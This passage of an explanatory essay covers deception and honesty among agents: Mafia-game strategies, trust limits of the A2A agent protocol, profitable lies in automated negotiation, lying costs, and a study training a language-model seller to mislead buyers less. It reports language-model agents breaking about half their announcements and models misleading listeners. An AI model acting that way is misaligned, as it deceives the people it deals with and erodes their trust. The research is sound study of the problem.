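which equals the old X. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale, and its average can't drift as the game goes on. This limits how likely a small mafia is to take over early. With 50 mafia members among 10,000 players, X starts at about 0.245. For the mafia to make up half the players while at least 100 remain, X would have to reach at least 24.5, a hundred times its starting value. Since X is never negative and its average stays at 0.245, that can happen at most 1% of the time. The citizens will therefore almost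 always still be in the majority when the group is small, and there they have a real chance of finding whoever is left. Braverman and colleagues use a second quantity, which tends to rise, to prove that a mafia many times larger than √R almost always wins.

In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) objected that the theorem doesn't establish the square-root result. His counterexamples let the ratio of M to √R, or the bounds on the mafia's chances, change with R. The theorem describes large groups once the ratio is fixed, so his objection doesn't seem to apply. Yao's own bounds also imply that a very small mafia's chance of winning is fairly close to M/√R.

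Adding citizens doesn't always help them. Migdał calculates that a lone mafia member wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% with nine. With four players, the mafia member has to survive a vote among four and then a tied vote between two, which is decided at random, so the probability is ¾ × ½. With nine, the votes are among nine, seven, five and finally three, so the probability is 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3.

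### One player with knowledge that others can trust

With a single Detective in the game, the mafia need a fixed share of the whole group, not just a multiple of its square root, to have a comparable chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues prove this for mafias that make up less than 1/49 of the players.

It would seem natural for the Detective to name mafia members, but that isn't enough. She can expect to survive for at most about R/4 rounds, in which she could identify around half the mafia. If a million players include 10,000 mafia members, the other 5,000 would still be five times the square root of the group. She helps more by telling citizens which other players are citizens, so that they can work together after her death. The citizens' plan has three stages:

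1. The Detective investigates players at random and keeps quiet, while the others vote at random.
2. She sends an encrypted list of the citizens she has found to everyone on it. She then asks the group to eliminate her, which reveals her role and shows that the list is genuine.
3. Each day, the highest-ranked survivor on the list picks someone who isn't on it and privately tells the others. They all vote for that player in an anonymous ballot, in which everyone else abstains. The whole group then eliminates the winner of the ballot.

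With 100 mafia members among 10,000 players, the first stage lasts 1,000 rounds, and the Detective has about an 80% chance of surviving it. If she does, she will have found about 800 citizens who are still in the game, far more than there are mafia members. By Braverman and colleagues' bounds, the citizens then lose at most about a quarter of the time, so overall they win roughly 60% of games or more. The same percentages hold for a million players with 10,000 mafia members, a game the mafia would almost certainly win if there were no Detective.

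The citizens verify the Detective's role and then trust her list, because a real Detective wins only if the citizens do. They verify the role by eliminating everyone who claims it, in the order they made the claim. The mafia therefore lose a member if one of them falsely claims to be the Detective, but the citizens lose their only investigator when they eliminate the real one. The mafia still have some chance of winning, because they may happen to kill the Detective before she has learned enough.

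Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, found a plan that spares the Detective and proved it optimal against a lone mafia member. Every player submits a message to a joint calculation, which publishes the messages in sorted order without revealing who sent which. The Detective's message contains a key for checking her signature. If the mafia member also sends a Detective's message, the group sees two such messages and knows that everyone except the two claimants is honest. The group votes out one claimant and, if necessary, the other the next day, which guarantees victory with five or more players. The mafia member does better to pose as a citizen, in which case the only Detective's message must be genuine.

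That message also contains a hidden elimination order, which the group can uncover only one name at a time by combining their pieces. They vote from the front of the order while the Detective investigates from the back, so they never waste a vote on her or on anyone she has cleared. When she finds the mafia member, she announces the name with her signature, which shows everyone that the announcement comes from the sender of the earlier message.

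In a game with 101 players, a lone mafia member wins about 12% of the time without a Detective. A Detective lowers that to about 1%, if Brand's conjecture that the mafia member's chance of winning approaches 1/n for large odd groups of n players is right. The plan depends on there being only one mafia member, because with two, one could pose as a citizen while the other posed as the Detective.

### What current standards for agents prove

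Software agents that belong to different companies need common rules for exchanging messages. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which began at Google, is one such standard. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the release of version 1.0 to March 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes that version as the first stable specification.

Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, its skills and how to reach it. Version 1.0 of the protocol introduced signed cards, which let another agent check who issued a card and whether anyone has changed it. The signature is optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, and the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" in a guide to the protocol.

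The protocol also requires an agent that makes a request to prove its identity. ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol* quotes the rule that a server must authenticate every incoming request, which it can do with methods such as passwords, access tokens or certificates. Proof of identity doesn't determine what an agent is allowed to do. In *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, Lin (2026) warns that a card is not an authorization decision and that operators still have to choose which cards to trust. The project's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has separate errors for a caller without valid credentials and a caller without permission.

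Each conversation is between a client and a server, and an identifier groups its tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server should list only the tasks that the requesting client has permission to see. These rules help keep one client's business private from other clients if the operator enforces them.

An agent with a signed card and valid credentials can still exaggerate its skills, quote a false price or promise a delivery it doesn't intend to make. To judge whether the agent is sincere, a listener would need to know what it believes and wants, but under the specification, agents can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Knowing an agent's identity does let a listener keep a record of its honesty, as long as the agent can't easily return under a new name.

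The signature on a card also doesn't cover the messages that follow. An agent could tell one client that it has a single item left and tell another that it has plenty. If the clients compared these messages, neither would have a signed statement to show, so they would be in the same position as Anna and Ben without signatures. To prevent this, developers would have to add signatures to the messages too.

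### Keeping secrets without telling different stories

Private channels can be very valuable to a team. Braverman and colleagues worked out a plan for a Detective in the game Mafia who can speak only in public. The mafia will hear any list of citizens she announces and can kill the people on it, so she waits until she has identified more than half the remaining players as citizens. She then publishes the list and has the group eliminate her, and the players on it vote out everyone else. If the mafia make up less than 1/72 of the group, this plan guarantees only a little over a 1/108 chance of success.

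That figure is a minimum, and the actual chance may be much higher. With private messages, the citizens' chance of winning approaches certainty as the mafia's share shrinks towards zero. The public plan doesn't achieve this, because even a mafia of about √R members may kill the Detective while she waits, and so keeps a real chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues don't know whether a better public plan exists.

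The same privacy also helps a speaker mislead her own listeners. A traitorous commander can send conflicting orders only because each messenger reports to one lieutenant, and the double-dealing winner in O'Neill and colleagues' board game also relied on privacy. Listeners can catch such a speaker by comparing what she told them, ideally with signed copies. But if one listener secretly works for the rival, comparing messages gives the rival the information the private channel was meant to protect.

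Commitments can reduce this conflict. Suppose a scout shares an open frequency with two teammates and a rival. She broadcasts a sealed commitment to her report, then sends each teammate the means to open it in an encrypted message. The rival hears the commitment but can't learn the report from it. Each teammate can check his report against the broadcast commitment without consulting the other, so the scout can't tell one "north" and the other "south". She can still commit to a false report, though, and a teammate who secretly works for the rival can still pass on a true one.

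## Can rules, penalties or training make honesty pay?

Rules and penalties can make honesty a speaker's most profitable policy, but only among parties who have accepted them, and most sets of rules leave some lies profitable. A rival who overhears a conversation has accepted no rules, so an honest speaker may still have to stay silent to protect herself. Training has made one language model mislead its listeners less in one task.

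### The hidden letter

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes two agents at a post office, each with letters to deliver on foot. Both must return to the post office, and only the distance they walk matters to them. They can shorten their walks by exchanging letters before they leave. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it would have walked alone minus the distance it walks under the deal.

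The agents bargain in rounds. In each round, both propose a deal at the same time, and neither may demand more than it did before. If neither concedes, the talks fail and each delivers its own letters. Under this protocol, agents with suitable strategies settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, and they toss a coin if two mirror-image deals are equally good. To find that deal they need to know each other's letters, so each begins by declaring what it has, though neither can look in the other's bag to check.

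Suppose a circular road has eight stops, one unit apart, with the post office at stop 0. Agent A has letters for stops 1 and 5, and agent B has one for stop 4. Each would walk 8 units alone. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who takes all the letters around the circle, so each walks 4 units on average and gains 4 compared with working alone.

Now A hides the letter for stop 1. It appears to have only stop 5 to visit, a walk of 6 units, so it can refuse any deal that makes it walk the full circle. B has to walk 8 anyway and can pass stop 5 on the way. The only deal left is for B to take both declared letters. A secretly walks to stop 1 and back, a distance of 2, and gains 6.

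In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin trace the problem to the small number of ways to divide the letters, which lets a liar steer the bargain towards a division that suits it. They propose letting the agents agree on a weighted coin, so that they share the declared saving equally. If A hides the letter, the declared distances are 6 and 8 and the combined trip is 8, which saves 6, or 3 each. A gets its 3 by accepting a 3/8 chance of walking the circle. Otherwise it still has to walk 2 to deliver the hidden letter, so it walks (3/8 × 8) + (5/8 × 2) = 4.25 on average.

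| A's average gain | A tells the truth | A hides a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed division, even coin for ties | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted coin | 4 | 3.75 |

An agent can also invent a letter. Suppose both agents have letters for a stop 1 unit away on one street and a stop 2 units away on another. If they are honest, a coin decides who gets the shorter walk, and each gains 3 on average. If A claims to have another letter for an address 3 units beyond the nearer stop, B will refuse that street, because it would have to walk 8 units there, compared with 6 to deliver all its own letters alone. A takes the street, turns back at the first stop and gains 4. If a weighted coin instead decides which agent delivers everything, A's longer list gives it a 3/4 chance of having to do so. Its average gain then falls to 1.5, even if it skips the imaginary address. The other quarter of the time, B makes the trip,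 asks for the letter and finds that it doesn't exist.

### Which lies still pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, worked out how far the remedy extends. They added a third lie, the decoy, which is a false task that the agent can make real on demand, for example by writing a letter on the spot. They also sorted domains by how the costs of tasks combine:

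- In a subadditive domain, doing two lists of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. Letters on any street map are an example.
- In a concave domain, an extra task also never adds more to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. This is true of letters when the streets have no loops.
- In a modular domain, combining two lists saves only the cost of the tasks that appear on both. Sending faxes is an example, if each connection has its own fixed price.

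Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The table lists the lies that benefit the liar in at least one case when two agents bargain and any discovered lie carries a heavy penalty.

| What the agents can agree on | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed division of tasks | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden |
| A weighted coin that gives one agent everything | decoy | none | none |
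| A weighted coin over any division | hidden, decoy | hidden | hidden |

Giving the agents more ways to divide the work can make a lie profitable again. Suppose six addresses lie on separate streets, each 1 unit from the post office. A and B each have letters for five of them, four of which are the same. If both are honest, each saves 4 units of travel. If A hides its letter for one of the shared addresses, the two may agree that A visits that address and one other with probability 3/4, while B visits the remaining four, and that they swap routes otherwise. A usually visits the hidden address anyway, so it saves 4.5 units. If a weighted coin had to assign the whole round to one agent, A would save only 3.83, less than by being honest. This example disproves Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 conjecture that weighted coins would make every undiscoverable lie unprofitable.

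Decoys are harder to stop. In one of the 1996 examples, A would walk 6 alone, B would walk 4, and the combined trip is 7, so honest agents save 1.5 each. A's route passes an address that the combined trip would miss, and A falsely claims to have a letter for it. A's declared distance is still 6, but the combined trip now appears to take 9. The agents agree that A will make the trip with probability 11/18. When it does, it skips the decoy and walks 7, so it saves 1.72 on average. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent can often plan such a lie without knowing the other's letters. If it knows that its own deliveries require a longer trip than the other agent's, it can add decoys along its route that may increase its savings and never reduce them.

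Their 1989 paper deters discoverable lies with an infinite penalty, but a small penalty can be enough. If A could not have produced the extra letter, B would have exposed the lie whenever B made the trip, which happens 7 times in 18. The lie raises A's gain by 2/9, so if the deal otherwise goes ahead, a fine worth more than 4/7 of a unit of walking would make the lie unprofitable. No fine deters a decoy, because A can always hand over the letter.

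In all these cases the agents can complete their own tasks without interfering with each other. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) also considered agents that have to arrange the same blocks and may want incompatible results. They found that an agent could gain by lying in some of those scenarios too.

### A mediator who bids for you

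Rosenschein and Zlotkin's lecture includes a simpler rule that rewards honesty. A telephone collects bids from three companies to carry a call, and the lowest bid wins. The lowest prices the companies could accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the winner is paid its own bid, the first company has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. It may bid 21 because it guesses that nobody else will go below 22, and then lose the call to a company with higher costs.

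If the winner receives the second-lowest bid, the first company does best to bid 18 cents a minute. It then gets 20 cents, and no other bid could raise that amount. Changing its bid could only make it lose a call it wanted, if it bid higher, or win a call at a loss, if it bid lower.

According to the revelation principle, a central result in the theory of designing rules, any outcome that people can reach by playing strategically under some set of rules can also arise under rules that ask them for their private information and make honesty their best choice. For example, a mediator could bid on behalf of companies if it knew how each would have bid at every possible cost. Each company reports its cost, and the mediator enters the bid the company would have chosen at that cost. The company has no reason to lie, because the mediator would then enter a bid that suits it less well.

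The companies now report honestly, but the mediator exaggerates on their behalf. The outcome is unchanged, so under the first telephone rule the call can still go to the wrong company. The principle guarantees honest reports, which may not improve the outcome.

It also requires a mediator whom everyone trusts to follow the rules after hearing the answers. If the first company reported that it would accept 18 cents, the telephone could offer it 18 cents instead of 20. A company that expected this would stop reporting its true cost.

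A mediator can help the scout whose teammate gains 2 and whose rival gains 3 from reaching the depot only if he has a private line to her teammate. She can then report honestly to the mediator and average 0.5, as she would with a private line of her own. If the mediator can only broadcast, he can do no better for her than to say nothing useful, because any real information would reach both her teammate and her rival.

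A rival outside the agreement can also undermine rules that work well for the parties. In the circular road example with the weighted coin, hiding a letter left A only 0.25 worse off. If the agents declare their letters on an open channel, and a competing courier could use the address to make A lose more than 0.25, then A does better by hiding the letter.

### Exaggeration at a price

Lying may also burden the liar directly, through fines, the work of faking evidence or a bad conscience. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik shows that a speaker who faces such burdens still exaggerates, by an amount that depends on how heavy they are.

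In a made-up example, a speaker knows a number s. The listener wants to act on s, but the speaker would like an action of s + 2. She loses the square of the distance between the listener's action and s + 2. She also pays k times the square of her exaggeration x. If the listener subtracts d from every report, she chooses x to minimize

(x − d − 2)² + kx²,

which gives x = (d + 2)/(1 + k). In equilibrium the listener subtracts exactly what she adds, so x = d, and therefore d = 2/k.

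| Price of lying, k | Exaggeration | What the speaker pays for it | Error of a listener who believes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | ½ | 1 | ½ |

A listener who knows the speaker's incentives recovers the true number in every row, so the speaker is penalized for exaggerations that gain her nothing. She can't stop exaggerating, because the listener would assume an honest report was an exaggeration of a smaller number. A higher penalty rate leaves her better off, since she exaggerates less and her total penalty falls. If a well-informed rival and a trusting teammate hear the same report, only the rival learns the true number.

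Most real scales have a highest and lowest number, unlike the one in the example. If speakers add about 2 and reports stop at 10, everyone whose true number is 8 or more says "10", and listeners can't tell them apart. Kartik finds that some speakers bunch together at the top like this however large the penalty for lying.

A fine for lying could keep the scout honest. She gets −1 for a believed truth and 0 for a believed lie, so the fine must be more than 1 if every lie is detected, and more than 4 if only one in four is. She would oppose such a rule, because she does better when everyone ignores her than when she is honest and believed.

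In other cases the speaker is better off with a fine. Suppose that when both listeners reach the depot, the scout gains 3 if the depot is at site 1 and loses 1 if it is at site 2. Without a fine she would always say "site 1", so her listeners would ignore her and guess, and she would average 0.5. With a fine of more than 1 for each lie, she tells the truth and her listeners believe her, so she averages 1 and never has to pay the fine.

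### Punishing broken agreements

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents carry out the deals they make. The language-model agents that Shi and colleagues studied were free to break their word, and did so for about half of their announcements. When no authority enforces agreements, the other agents can punish whoever breaks them.

Suppose two players agree to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. A player who breaks the agreement gets 5 instead of 3, and the victim gets 0. The victim can then give up 1 to take 4 from the player who broke the agreement. This threat deters a player who expects the victim to carry it out more than half the time.

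But the victim may have no reason to punish. Punishment doesn't bring back what the victim lost, so if the two will never meet again, the victim does better to keep the 1 it would give up by punishing. If they will meet again and punishment restores cooperation, the victim gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round, which makes up for the lost 1 in a single round. This reason disappears near the end of the game, when a patient liar would choose to lie. In a larger group, everyone gains when somebody punishes the offender, but only the punisher gives anything up, so each may wait for another to do it.

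A designer can make the threat believable by building agents that always punish a breach. The receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game did something similar by refusing all further offers from a suspected deceiver, which often reduced its own earnings. Such agents also need to distinguish a lie from a change of mind. When GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements in Shi and colleagues' volunteering game, they had seldom planned to, but an agent that judged them only by their actions would have punished every breach.

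### Training a more honest seller

Instead of using rules or fines to change what an agent gains from a lie, developers can change the agent itself through training. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained a language model to mislead its listeners less over a whole conversation. In their main task, language models play a seller who knows the facts about a house and a buyer whom the seller tries to persuade to visit it.

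Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by what the buyer ends up believing. Let φᵢ be 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, let bᵢ be the buyer's belief about that feature, and let n be the number of statements the seller makes. The measure, which they call belief misalignment, is

(1/n) × [Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ at the end| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ at the start|].

For example, if the house has no garage and the seller's hints about parking raise the buyer's belief that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9, the feature adds 0.4 to the sum. The hints count even if every word is true. Another language model estimates the buyer's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations for deception, and the ratings correlated at 0.79 with this measure, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

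The measure does not account for the speaker's purpose, so it also counts accidental misinformation. The raw score is negative when the buyer ends up better informed, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so the results are easier to read as comparisons between models than as amounts of deception.

Ordinary safety training had mixed effects. A small Llama model scored 0.13 for nutrition advice with the training and 0.44 without it. In the house task, a larger Llama model scored 0.67 with the training and 0.20 without it. Telling a model to be truthful was no more reliable. It raised the larger Llama model's score in the house task to 0.75, while Gemma, a Google model, fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

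Abdulhai and colleagues then trained versions of the small Llama model on the house task, using about 9,700 examples. Some versions imitated conversations, and others learned from rewards. The table gives average scores on new examples.

| Version of the small model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
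| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewards for success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewards for less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Rewarding a model for deceiving less cut its deception score by 77.6% compared with ordinary safety training. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice of task performance, although success fell by about a quarter. The honesty training may not have caused the drop, because a version trained only to succeed did no better, but that version used a different algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact. A version trained to imitate filtered conversations halved the deception score without losing any success, which suggests that much of the original deception wasn't helping the seller.

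Part of the improvement may also be specific to the measure. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded the seller for a low score and judged the result by the same score, so the seller may have learned to score well with the program that estimates the buyer's beliefs. They reported results for the trained versions only on the house task, with a buyer who had no instructions to be suspicious. Using human buyers and unfamiliar tasks would be a stronger test.

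This reward would create another problem on a shared channel. The score falls when a listener learns something true, so an agent gains more from disclosing a fact than from withholding it. A house buyer would want this, but the same reward would train a scout to inform her rivals. The designer could avoid this by scoring only teammates' beliefs, or only the answers the agent chooses to give.

### Can an honest agent keep a secret?

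One objection to building agents that never lie is that rivals could exploit them. In Crawford's example of Calais and Normandy, an attacker who had to announce his true target would get a payoff of zero if the defender believed him, compared with an average of 7/12 if he made no announcement.

Honesty doesn't require disclosure. The attacker can decline to name his target and get his 7/12 back. A scout who would lose 1 by telling the truth can say nothing and lose only 0.5. With a secret coin toss and an announced method, she can even inform her teammate in public without lying. Honesty does rule out the lie that would earn the scout 0 if believed, but only a listener who reasons badly would believe it.

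Silence hides what a speaker knows as long as she would stay silent whatever the truth was. But if some truths suit her and others don't, listeners take her silence to mean the truth she would rather hide. A ban on lying therefore forces her to reveal bad news too, even if she is allowed to refuse to answer.

Silence can also reveal that there is something to hide. Suppose there is a depot on half of all days, equally likely to be at either of two sites. Reaching it is worth 3 to the rival, and the drive reduces its payoff by 1. Without any news, the rival has a 1/4 chance of picking the right site, so the expected payoff from the trip is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and it stays at home. But if the scout reports "no depot" on empty days and says nothing on the others, the rival can infer from her silence that a depot exists. Its chance of picking the right site rises to 1/2, which raises the expected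 payoff to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it sets out.

To prevent this, she must also stay silent on empty days, which deprives her teammate of harmless news. She has to adopt the policy before she knows the facts and keep to it even when speaking would help her. A direct question makes this harder, because if an agent usually says "no" and once declines to answer, the answer is probably "yes". An honest agent that expects hostile questions should therefore refuse to discuss certain subjects at all.

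An honest player in Mafia faces the same choice. She can't protect the real Detective by falsely claiming the role, but the loyal players can all refuse to discuss their roles. This works only if the ordinary townspeople, who have nothing to hide, also refuse.
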